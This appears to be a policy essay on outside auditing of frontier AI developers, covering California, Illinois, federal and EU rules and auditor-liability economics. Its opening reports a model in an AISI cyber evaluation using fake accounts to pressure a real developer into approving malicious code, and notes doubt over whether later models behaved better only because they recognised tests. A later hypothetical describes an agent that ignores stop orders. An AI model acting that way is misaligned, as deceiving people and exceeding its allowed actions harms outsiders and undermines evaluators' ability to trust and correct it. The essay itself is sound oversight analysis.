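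More realistic tests would be harder for models to recognise as tests, but they can be dangerous. AISI gave agents internet access in one cybersecurity evaluation because a real attacker would have it. During that evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realised they were being tested.

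AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since resumed most of its testing, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Those precautions protect outsiders but may also make tests easier for a model to detect.

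## Laws that give AI auditors a role

Outside evaluators of AI models have mostly worked by invitation. Two American states began to change that in 2026. Illinois required the largest developers to have an audit every year, although few people had ever done one, and California set rules for AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them.

### California's rules for auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates a special status for some auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register for all of them.

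The signed text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO). The auditor must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in choosing the metrics and methods for doing so. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, criteria, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

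An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the developer it assesses, but may not agree to terms that tie the payment to the result. This prevents only the most obvious conflict of interest, because an IVO may still want to keep the developer as a client. Arthur Andersen had a strong reason to keep Enron as a client even without a bonus for each clean opinion. The agency must also consider whether an IVO is free of the developer's control, but the developer can still hire a different IVO the next year.

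Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report covers the IVO's own methods, governance and funding, and need not include its findings about developers.

AB 1405 applies to more auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only measures how well a model can hack might therefore not have to register.

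Registered auditors must follow several rules on independence:

- They may not audit a company if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. A reasonable audit fee does not count as one.
- They may not evaluate controls or systems that they materially designed, built or operated for the client.
- They may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the matters under audit.
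- Nobody working on an audit may seek or negotiate for a job with the client while it continues.

An earlier draft would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. Under the signed version, an auditor can ask the client for a job within days of delivering a favourable report.

The rules on the report's contents are better. The auditor must describe the scope, the results, any deficiencies, and whether the client followed its own safety protocols within that scope. The auditor must also list anything in scope that it did not examine, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. Under such a rule, EY would have had to disclose the missing interviews and late data to readers of its Wirecard report.

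An AI auditor's report goes to the client, and neither California law requires anyone to publish it. The auditor must keep supporting documents for ten years, which would help a court trace the evidence. But the auditor could still discard notes that contradict the results, as Andersen's policy encouraged.

AB 1405 sets no fines. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority, but must first give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. Removal ends the auditor's right to sell covered audits. Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards count as meeting the rules on independence and reporting, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

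### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

SB 813 started as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, then turned it into an AI bill sponsored by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises the drafts, which gave certification less and less legal force.

In the first AI version, the Attorney General would have designated private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organisations for renewable three-year terms. Each would have submitted its own plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models escaping control, and then certified models under that plan. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the certificate would have been an affirmative defence, which lets the defendant win even if the claimant proves everything else.

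The next version reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. A new draft, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) dates to 5 January 2026, omitted the presumption, created a state commission on AI standards and renamed the private bodies IVOs. Legislators later dropped the commission and gave its remaining work to the Government Operations Agency.

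The signed law's provision on lawsuits came from amendments described in *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July. In a case alleging that an AI system caused harm, the fact that someone has performed an audit using a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

Suppose a certified AI agent wrecks a factory's machinery, and the developer's emails show that its staff knew the agent sometimes ignored orders to stop. Under the first version, the certificate would apparently have defeated the factory owner's claim despite the emails. Under the second, the owner could have used the emails to rebut the presumption, if the owner's lawyers could obtain them. Under the signed law, the certificate and the emails are both evidence, and the court decides how much weight to give each.

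That is a small benefit for the developer, since a court would probably have admitted a competent audit anyway. The wording makes the fact of an audit relevant whether or not the developer did well in it, so a claimant can presumably use a critical report too. It does not require the auditor to be an IVO, so IVO status has no legal effect of its own in a lawsuit. No audit can qualify until the agency has identified standards.

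SB 813 also protects developers by not making anyone liable solely for failing to meet a standard under the law. The law disclaims any state endorsement of an AI system. It is unclear whether "an action" includes a criminal prosecution.

### The case for a legal shield

Dean Ball, an American AI policy writer, makes the best-known argument for the original bargain in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers who choose to take part. In exchange, those developers would be protected from tort claims (civil claims for damages) over customers' misuse of their models.

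Ball's protection is narrower than the first version of SB 813, which covered injuries caused by the model however they came about. Ball's protection might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, because no customer had misused anything.

Courts make tort rules one case at a time, after the harm, so a developer cannot know in advance which precautions a jury will consider reasonable. A specialist certifier could tell the developer beforehand and update its guidance every few months, much faster than a legislature could. Several certifiers could try different methods.

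The shield would also give developers a reason to volunteer for audits. Under SB 813 as signed, which lacks the shield, a developer that pays a million dollars for a thorough audit gets a report that its opponents may be able to use in court. A cautious lawyer could reasonably advise against an audit, although customers or insurers might still insist on one.

Protecting certified companies from lawsuits makes a lenient certificate more valuable. A company that wants a certificate only for marketing has some reason to care whether people trust it. A certificate that blocks lawsuits is useful even if nobody trusts it, so the developer will prefer whichever certifier requires the least. Vale found an auditor willing to certify its dam after Potamos refused, even though the certificate gave it no immunity.

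Ball relies on government oversight to guard against this. An official could withdraw a lenient certifier's authority, and the threat might keep other certifiers strict. But if that certifier covered several large developers, they could all lose their protection at once, so the official would be under pressure to wait, as the EU was when it extended old certificates for medical devices.

With a shield, the factory owner in the example would also lose the right to compensation because of a contract between the developer and a certifier, which the owner never agreed to. Once certified, a developer would have less reason to take further precautions, even cheap ones its own staff had recommended.

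The state of the science is another reason for caution. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, and that there is little agreement on the key risks. A certifier cannot give a developer useful certainty about whether it has taken reasonable care if nobody knows what result an adequate system should get.

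A rebuttable presumption would avoid the worst of these problems, because a claimant with good evidence could still win. But claimants would have to get that evidence from inside the developer, which is hard without a prosecutor's powers. California was probably right to drop both versions for now, although this leaves the state with a voluntary system that offers little reward for taking part.

### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

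California legislators had tried to require audits before. A 2025 draft of SB 53, the state's transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety protocols, with the results going to the Attorney General. The final law left out this requirement. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several other bills with audit requirements and reports that by July 2026 none had become law with the requirement intact.

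In a letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other industry groups reasonably objected that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to have recognised credentials and clear standards, and to face consequences for misconduct. SB 813 and AB 1405 were partly an attempt to provide these, but TechNet also opposed SB 813, arguing that a separate Californian framework would add to a patchwork of state rules.

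Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. It applies to developers that make large foundation models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and update it every year. The framework must cover risks from both internal use and public release.

These developers must also hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have enough authority. The report must disclose the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead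 auditor must sign it.

The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can obtain the full report. The developer must post a high-level summary on its website. The California committee's description of the law mentions no protection from lawsuits for a developer that passes the audit.

An Illinois audit would be useful evidence in a procedures defence, because the auditor has to check whether the developer did what it promised. It would be weaker evidence that the promises were good enough. The report on internal controls might show that the framework was undemanding, depending on how critical the auditor was willing to be.

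The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist for frontier AI. Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a column in a trade publication for accountants, that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". This slightly overstates the problem, since accountants know how to check whether a company followed a written procedure, and groups such as METR know how to test models. But few organisations can do both, and the first annual audits will probably vary widely in quality.

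Requiring developers to hire AI auditors may be the quickest way to create the profession, since firms have little reason to train auditors without that requirement. But the early audit reports may look more authoritative than they are.

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study whether the state should have a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) that assess how well AI models meet standards for preventing injury and property damage, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. HB 797 does not require audits or license auditors, although Virginia is sometimes listed as the third state with an AI audit law, for example in the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, a campaign group that has advised legislators on these laws, expects a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study goes well.

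### Federal bills and a voluntary accord

No federal law requires AI developers to have an outside audit, but members of Congress have proposed several ways to require one. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Under the draft, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license independent verification organizations (IVOs), set rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest, and discipline those that broke the rules. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted documents and access to staff.

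The draft's IVOs would check compliance and also assess whether the developer's framework, governance and risk controls were adequate. The adequacy question is much closer to the one in a procedures defence than the question Illinois auditors have to answer. It is also harder, because there are few agreed standards of adequacy. The federal center would receive the results and could refer cases to the Attorney General.

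Trahan has since proposed the FRONTIER Act, which relies on independent audits but sets no binding federal safety standards, so it is less clear what a developer would have to do to pass an audit. The SAFE AI Act, another discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported that neither proposal had become law by early December 2026.

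Government evaluators would not depend on the developer for fees, which would remove the client-pays problem. They could still grow too close to the people they worked beside every day, and the government would have to compete with AI companies for the same experts.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a private version with more public reporting. Developers would have to give an independent evaluator their most capable models and an unredacted copy of their latest risk report. The evaluator would publish a review covering the quality of the analysis, any unjustified redactions, and whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions. It would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise generally be free to publish what it liked, including complaints about the developer's behavior during the review. METR had less freedom than that in its investigation at OpenAI.

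The Trump administration has so far relied on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether their safety controls work.

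The accord does not specify who is qualified to make these assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may perform them, but the criticism is correct. A company could satisfy the accord by hiring the firm that designed its controls. AB 1405 would forbid this for a covered audit.

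*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports deadlines that the companies agreed to in December. Each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, and each company will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by then.

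The auditors will therefore start work before the companies have to settle the standards for the controls. This could be useful if the auditors can criticise the draft standards, although they would then be partly assessing their own advice. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

### Outside assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by how they are used and has separate rules for general-purpose models. "High-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure, must pass a conformity assessment before sale. Most developers of these systems do the assessment themselves.

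A notified body has to be involved mainly in two situations. The first is AI for biometric identification and similar uses, if the developer has not fully applied the official technical standards. The second is AI in products that already need a notified body under other laws, such as many medical devices. In the biometric cases, the notified body examines the developer's quality system and technical documentation, and audits the quality system periodically. Its certificate lasts up to four years. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

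The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus" package in November 2025 because the technical standards were late. The package moves these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

No notified body certifies general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful ones have had to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

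A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to testing the models themselves. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process. The developer can also skip this step if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

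The second exception is practical while there are so few evaluators, but a developer that offers poor terms or little time is more likely to find no evaluator and so qualify for it. Following the code helps a developer show the Commission that it complies with the Act, but does not give it immunity from claims for damages.

### Who picks the auditor

These schemes differ a lot in how much they demand, as the table shows.

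| Scheme | Who needs an outside assessment | How often | Against what | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody; voluntary | No set interval | State law and recognised standards | Information about auditors, but not their findings |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Every year | The law, including the developer's own framework | High-level summary |
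| Great American AI Act (draft) | Large frontier developers | Twice a year | The Act, plus the adequacy of the framework and risk controls | Combined findings from many audits |
| White House accord | Six signatories; voluntary | No set interval | The company's own safety controls | No publication among the dated commitments |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most powerful models | Before release, with exceptions | Systemic risks under the code | Summaries where needed to assess or reduce risks |

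Under all five laws, the developer chooses the auditor. Licensing and registration limit the choice, and could exclude a firm that sells certificates without auditing. They do much less to reduce the pressure on a competent auditor that knows the client can replace it.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes a federal clearinghouse in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, fund them with industry fees, and assign them to audits as a neutral intermediary, so that companies could not choose their own auditors.

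The Federation's case for the plan is partly about American constitutional law. Recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced federal agencies' independence and the deference that courts give to their expertise. The Federation therefore doubts that an agency could do neutral technical testing itself, and would have the government supervise private auditors instead. This is a fair worry, but a government that can pressure its own testers might also pressure a clearinghouse.

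The plan closely resembles the Gujarat reform, which made auditors more accurate but also relied on back-checks, so the evidence would better support a clearinghouse that sent a second team to repeat some of the tests. The clearinghouse would also need enough auditors to choose from. If only three firms can examine a frontier developer and two of them already advise it, only one is left.

The fees would be opt-in, which is a weakness. A developer that expects a bad report has the most reason to stay out, and a clearinghouse that needs members' money has some reason to please them. Congress could solve this by making participation compulsory for the largest developers. Alternatively, it could keep the scheme voluntary and give legal credit only to audits by an assigned auditor. This would be safer than the first version of SB 813 because a developer could not earn the credit by choosing a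 lenient certifier.

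## Whether auditors should be liable for clean opinions

A developer that picks its own auditor can reward a lenient one, and assigning auditors centrally would remove much of that reward. A legislature could instead let developers choose and make auditors liable when a clean opinion turns out to be wrong. Existing law imposes less of this liability than one might expect, because an auditor is liable mainly to the company that hired it, which has the least reason to complain about a clean opinion.

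### Clients, lenders and investors

An auditor that does careless work breaks its contract with the client and can owe the client damages. The claim often comes from whoever takes over the client after it collapses, as when Wirecard's administrator sued EY. In the United States, the government's deposit insurer took over the failed Colonial Bank and sued PwC for missing a $2.3 billion fraud. A court awarded $625.3 million (Coffee 2019, *Why Do Auditors Fail?*), and PwC settled the following year for $335 million.

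Outsiders have a much harder time holding auditors liable, largely because of Cardozo's 1931 New York judgment in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*. Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, relied on loans. In 1924 its accountants certified a balance sheet showing a net worth of just over $1 million and gave the company 32 numbered copies, knowing that it would show them to lenders. Stern was in fact insolvent. An employee had written about $706,000 of invented sales into the ledger by hand, and the accountants never checked the entry against the other books. They had sampled about 200 invoices, but did not claim that the sample included any of the 17 behind the false entry.

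A lender called Ultramares relied on the certificate and lost money when Stern went bankrupt. A jury awarded it $187,576. New York's highest court agreed that the accountants had been careless but overturned the award. Cardozo wrote that if a careless slip made auditors liable to everyone who read their work, they would face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Outsiders could still sue for fraud, which included certifying accounts without a genuine belief in them. Gross carelessness could be evidence of fraud, so the court ordered a new trial on that claim.

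Cardozo distinguished an earlier case in which a seller of beans had asked public weighers to certify the weight and send the buyer a copy. The weighers had to compensate the buyer for their mistake because the certificate's whole purpose was to inform the buyer. An AI auditor could be liable in the same way for a report written for one named customer, but probably not for one that ended up on the developer's website.

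Other courts have shared Cardozo's worry. In a Massachusetts ruling reproduced in *Economic Harm* (2025), the court refused to protect every foreseeable reader of an audit report, partly because the client controls who receives it. In 1992 California's highest court held in *Bily v Arthur Young* that an auditor owes its duty of care in conducting an audit only to the client, although people whom the auditor meant to influence can sue over careless misstatements in the report. This rule will presumably be the starting point for the liability of auditors on California's new AI register.

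The leading English case is *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity, a maker of electrical equipment, and then the whole company. It claimed to have relied on audited accounts showing a profit of £1.3 million, when Fidelity had really lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care over its share purchases, even if they could foresee a takeover bid, so it did not matter whether the audit was careless.

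All these claimants had read the accounts and lost money. Someone injured by an AI system has probably never heard of the audit, but courts are more willing to compensate physical injury than financial loss. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a light aircraft as airworthy owed a duty to a passenger hurt when it crashed. But in 1995 the House of Lords had rejected a claim by cargo owners against a surveyor who let a damaged ship sail before it sank. An auditor who carelessly approved an AI system controlling a chemical plant might therefore have to compensate injured workers, while one who approved a hacking agent might owe its victims nothing for their lost business. In the EU, the Schmitt ruling left the liability of notified bodies largely to national law.

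### American securities law

Investors have stronger rights when they buy newly issued shares. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers false statements in the registration statement, which a company files before offering shares to the public. *IPO Gatekeeper Liability* (2025) explains that the company's liability is virtually strict. An auditor that agreed to be named as having certified the accounts is also liable for errors in them, unless it proves that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the accounts were accurate. A company using a procedures defence is in much the same position, because it must prove its own care after something has gone wrong.

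Section 11 also covers other professionals who consent to being named as having certified part of a registration statement. If an AI developer cited a safety audit in its registration statement, with the auditor's consent, investors might be able to sue the auditor under this section, but people harmed by the AI system could not unless they had also bought shares.

Once shares are trading, investors mostly have to prove fraud, which requires showing that the auditor acted knowingly or recklessly. The Supreme Court ruled in *Central Bank of Denver* (1994) that investors cannot sue people who merely assisted someone else's fraud. In *Stoneridge* (2008), it barred claims against suppliers whose sham deals had helped a cable company inflate its revenue, because investors had not relied on anything the suppliers said. The SEC can still act against people who assist a fraud.

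An auditor that signs a false opinion makes its own statement, so these rulings mainly protect those who contribute to the opinion without signing it. In an AI audit, that could include a specialist laboratory that gave the lead auditor misleading test results.

Congress also reduced auditors' exposure to liability. A 1995 statute made it harder to start a securities fraud case and generally required defendants who had not knowingly broken the law to pay only their own share of the damages. A 1998 statute moved many class actions out of state courts. Boatright (2007) lists both among the changes that weakened gatekeepers' incentives before the scandals of the early 2000s.

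### Britain's offence of misleading audit reports

*Companies Act 2006, Section 507* (2006) also makes British auditors criminally liable if they knowingly or recklessly cause an audit report on a company's annual accounts to include anything materially "misleading, false or deceptive". The same applies if they knowingly or recklessly leave out certain warnings, for example that the auditor did not get all the information it needed. The only penalty is a fine, which has no upper limit in the Crown Court.

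"Recklessly" is a demanding standard. According to ICAEW's *Audit-related provisions*, a note by a British accountants' institute, the government took it to mean that the auditor personally knew a risk was unreasonable and took it anyway. Auditors who had sincerely convinced themselves that bad accounts were sound would be innocent. A prosecutor would need evidence like the email in which a TÜV SÜD engineer doubted that his firm could properly sign the declaration for the Brumadinho dam.

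The same Act let auditors limit their liability to a "fair and reasonable" amount if shareholders agreed each year. The ICAEW says this followed extensive lobbying by the profession. It also worried that auditors might think the new offence criminalised honest mistakes, and asked for guidance to prosecutors that would rule this out.

The offence applies only to reports on annual accounts, and only to people eligible to be the company's auditor. Someone who recklessly certified an AI developer's safety procedures would not commit it, though a dishonest certifier might be guilty of fraud.

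### Why make a gatekeeper pay

The theory behind auditor liability comes from legal scholar Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986), which defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can "disrupt misconduct by withholding" their cooperation. Someone who wants to commit fraud may be hard to deter, but may need an accountant's signature. The accountant usually gains much less from the fraud and so should be easier to deter.

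Kraakman set four conditions for holding gatekeepers, such as auditors, liable to work. The misconduct must be serious and hard to deter by punishing the wrongdoer. Gatekeepers must not already have enough reason to prevent it. They must be able to stop it even if the wrongdoer looks for another gatekeeper, and the law must be able to get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

AI auditors would struggle most to meet the requirement to stop misconduct, because a developer can usually release a model without a favourable audit. The Illinois law requires one audit a year rather than approval before each release. Auditors would become stronger gatekeepers if courts gave their certificates a lot of weight, because developers would need a certificate to protect themselves from conviction. But a developer could still replace a strict auditor, as Vale did at Brumadinho.

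It is also unclear how much auditor liability adds when the company is already liable. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that it is justified only if it helps deter wrongdoing more cheaply than relying on the company and its staff, which is very hard to show. This is a good objection if a certificate has little effect on the developer's own liability. But if the certificate gets the developer acquitted, the threat of conviction does little to deter it, and someone else needs a reason to be careful.

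### Can reputation do the job?

Some judges and scholars have argued that auditors don't need the threat of liability. In a 1990 case quoted by Coffee, Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that it would be irrational for accountants to join a client's fraud, because their reputation is worth far more than one client's fees.

Partnoy (2004), in *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, replies that a firm can treat its reputation like any other asset and use it up when that is profitable. An auditor with a good name can sell undeserved clean opinions for years before anyone notices. Eckstein and Shapira (2024), in *Compliance Gatekeepers*, add that the outside advisers who build and check companies' compliance programmes want a reputation for strictness with the public and for leniency with the managers who hire them. Managers benefit from both reputations, because prosecutors give a company more credit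 for hiring an adviser they respect.

*IPO Gatekeeper Liability* argues that norms and reputation have been more successful than liability in share offerings. But investment banks bring companies to market repeatedly, and investors soon see how the shares perform. Serious AI failures may be much rarer, so an AI auditor could keep a good reputation for a long time even if its work was poor.

### When leniency pays

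A simple calculation illustrates how large damages need to be. Suppose an auditor can keep a client by overlooking its inadequate procedures. Let *F* be the fees it keeps and *p* the chance that the failure comes to light and someone traces it to the auditor. *L* is the damages the auditor would then pay, and *R* is the business it would lose because of the harm to its reputation. Leniency is profitable if:

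*F* > *p*(*L* + *R*)

In an invented example, an auditor earns €10 million in fees for an unjustified clean opinion, with a 5% chance of being exposed and a reputational loss of €20 million if it is. The expected reputational loss is only €1 million, so whether the auditor is deterred depends largely on the damages it would have to pay.

| Damages the auditor pays | Expected cost of leniency | Gain from leniency |
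|---|---|---|
| None | €1 million | €9 million |
| €16 million | €1.8 million | €8.2 million |
| €50 million | €3.5 million | €6.5 million |
| €180 million | €10 million | None |
| €2 billion | €101 million | A loss of €91 million |

If an AI system caused €2 billion of damage and the auditor had to pay for all of it, the auditor could expect to lose far more from leniency than it gained. But if damages were capped at €16 million, Germany's limit for ordinary negligence in auditing listed companies, leniency would still be very profitable, because liability would add only €800,000 to the €1 million that the auditor already expects to lose from damage to its reputation.

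The auditor's assets and insurance also cap what it can pay. A firm with €50 million in assets and insurance cannot pay €2 billion, whatever a court orders, so the €50 million row describes its incentives better. Even that figure may be too high. If €40 million of it comes from an insurer, the auditor risks only €10 million plus its reputation, and its expected cost falls to €1.5 million. The insurer might restore the incentive by raising the premium or inspecting the auditor's work, but only if it can tell good auditors from bad ones.

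The chance of exposure matters as much as the damages. Eckstein and Shapira find that American compliance advisers almost never face lawsuits, even after enormous failures. Claimants generally have to show bad faith, which requires internal documents. The managers who have these documents don't want to go to court, where the adviser might reveal embarrassing facts about them. If better access to records raised the chance of exposure from 5% to 10%, the damages needed to deter the auditor would fall from €180 million to €80 million.

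The auditor in the example chooses to be lenient, so the example does not cover a biased auditor who sincerely believes the procedures are good. The risk of heavy damages might still lead that auditor's firm to pay for a second reviewer with no ties to the client. The firm's interests can also differ from those of the partner in charge of the audit, whose career may depend on one large client.

### Strict liability with a limit

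Partnoy proposed strict liability for auditors in 2001, and Coffee proposed his own version in 2004, after Enron's collapse. Under strict liability, an auditor pays if the accounts it certified were materially false, however careful it was. Courts would avoid the expensive task of deciding whether the auditor had been careful enough, and auditors would behave more like insurers. Partnoy and Coffee both thought unlimited strict liability was too harsh, but they disagreed about how to limit it.

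Coffee proposed limiting an auditor's liability to a multiple of its highest recent annual income from the client, for example ten times. Partnoy preferred a percentage of the damages the client had to pay. The auditor and client would agree on the percentage, subject to a legal minimum, and disclose it to investors.

Suppose an AI auditor earns €1 million a year from a developer. Under Coffee's cap, set at ten times that annual fee, the auditor would pay at most €10 million, whether the developer owed €20 million or €2 billion. Under Partnoy's method, set at 5% of what the developer owed, the auditor would pay €1 million in the smaller case and €100 million in the larger one.

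Partnoy argues that a revenue limit makes auditors too careful about small frauds and not careful enough about large ones. It also discourages an auditor from charging more for a risky client, because the higher fee would raise its liability. The total amount auditors pay might not differ much. Partnoy cites an average American audit fee of $1.3 million, and ten times that would be $13 million. Average settlements in securities class actions were roughly $15 million to $25 million.

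Coffee objected that the few large audit firms might all offer the lowest percentage allowed, and that investors might ignore the figure during a boom. Managers might also prefer an auditor with little to lose, because such an auditor would be easier to persuade. Partnoy takes the last objection most seriously, and it is the reason for the legal minimum.

Percentages would fit AI harm better, because the damage from a single failure could be thousands of times the audit fee. But under Partnoy's version the auditor pays a share of what the client pays, so an auditor whose certificate helped the developer defeat a claim would owe nothing. An AI auditor should instead pay a share of the victims' losses. The law would also have to define a wrong opinion. An accident does not prove that the procedures were inadequate, so liability should require a finding that they were.

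By 2019, Coffee was recommending a different approach for Britain and Europe, where investors find it hard to sue as a group. A regulator would publish grades for auditors on a fixed curve, so it could not give them all top marks. Holders of perhaps 10% of a company's shares could then put a replacement auditor to a shareholder vote. Publicly grading AI auditors would also be useful. Shareholder votes would help less, since a developer's shareholders may profit from a lenient audit while outsiders suffer the harm.

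### Objections to making auditors pay

Liability might drive auditors out of the market. According to the January 2026 plan that proposed the AI Assurance Levels, auditors usually have much less money than developers and might sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems. Those systems most need an outside check. The auditors who stayed could also be the wrong ones, because a firm with no assets has little to fear from a lawsuit. A legislature that introduced liability would therefore need to require auditors to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance.

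Auditors might not be able to buy insurance against this liability. Insurers set premiums from past losses, and there are hardly any for AI audits. Some have started to exclude AI harms from their ordinary policies. Insurers also rely on different clients having accidents at different times, which may not happen if auditors use the same tools. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models auditors that share the same underlying technology. In that model, adding more auditors eventually stops reducing the chance that all of them miss a fault. A shared weakness could then lead to claims against many auditors at once. A cap on liability would make the risk easier to insure but would weaken deterrence.

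Insurance could also change who hires the auditor. The accounting scholar Joshua Ronen, whom Partnoy cites, proposed that companies buy insurance against errors in their accounts and that the insurer choose the auditor. An insurer that must pay for those errors has good reason to want a strict audit. In AI, this could work for ordinary commercial losses, but probably not for a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover.

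Auditors who fear liability may write defensive opinions that list many exceptions and cover as little as possible. Some of this would be useful, since a court wants to know what the auditor did not examine. But auditors may also do less work to limit their liability. Rules setting a minimum scope for audits would reduce this risk, as would holding auditors liable for hiding gaps in the evidence.

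Liability could also shift blame away from the developer. Eckstein and Shapira describe a loop in which managers blame the experts they relied on, and the experts blame the information that managers gave them. They suggest that prosecutors give a company credit for using outside experts only if those experts face a real threat of liability, or at least have to disclose their work. The legislature should make clear that the auditor's liability does not reduce the developer's. A developer that lied to its auditor should not be able to recover its losses from the auditor.

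If auditors are liable whenever a court finds the developer's procedures inadequate, they have a strong financial interest in the developer's acquittal, which the developer might welcome. Their staff would then be biased witnesses at the trial, and jurors should know about the money at stake.

### Choosing a rule

The main options differ in what triggers them and in which auditors they are likely to deter.

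| Rule | When the auditor faces a penalty | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A claimant proves careless work | Careful auditors are safe | Few agreed standards for AI audits |
| Capped strict liability | The opinion was wrong, even after careful work | No argument about how careful the auditor was | A cap low enough to insure may not deter |
| Proportionate liability | The auditor was at fault, but it pays only its share | Damages match the auditor's part in the harm | Victims lose out if the developer cannot pay the rest |
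| Loss of licence | A regulator finds serious failings | Works on firms with no money | Regulators may hesitate if few auditors exist |
| Criminal liability for recklessness | A prosecutor proves that the auditor knew the risk was unreasonable | Individuals cannot pass the risk to an insurer | Misses carelessness and honest bias |

Proportionate liability can still deter lenient audits if the harm is large. In the €2 billion example, an auditor found 10% responsible would owe €200 million, just enough to make leniency unprofitable. At 5%, the auditor would owe €100 million, and leniency would still be profitable.

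A firm that lost its licence could lose all its future business, but a regulator with only three or four capable auditors may not dare close one. Andersen's collapse left most large companies with four audit firms to choose from. Suspending the individual who signed the opinion is more realistic, and affects the person who decided to be lenient.

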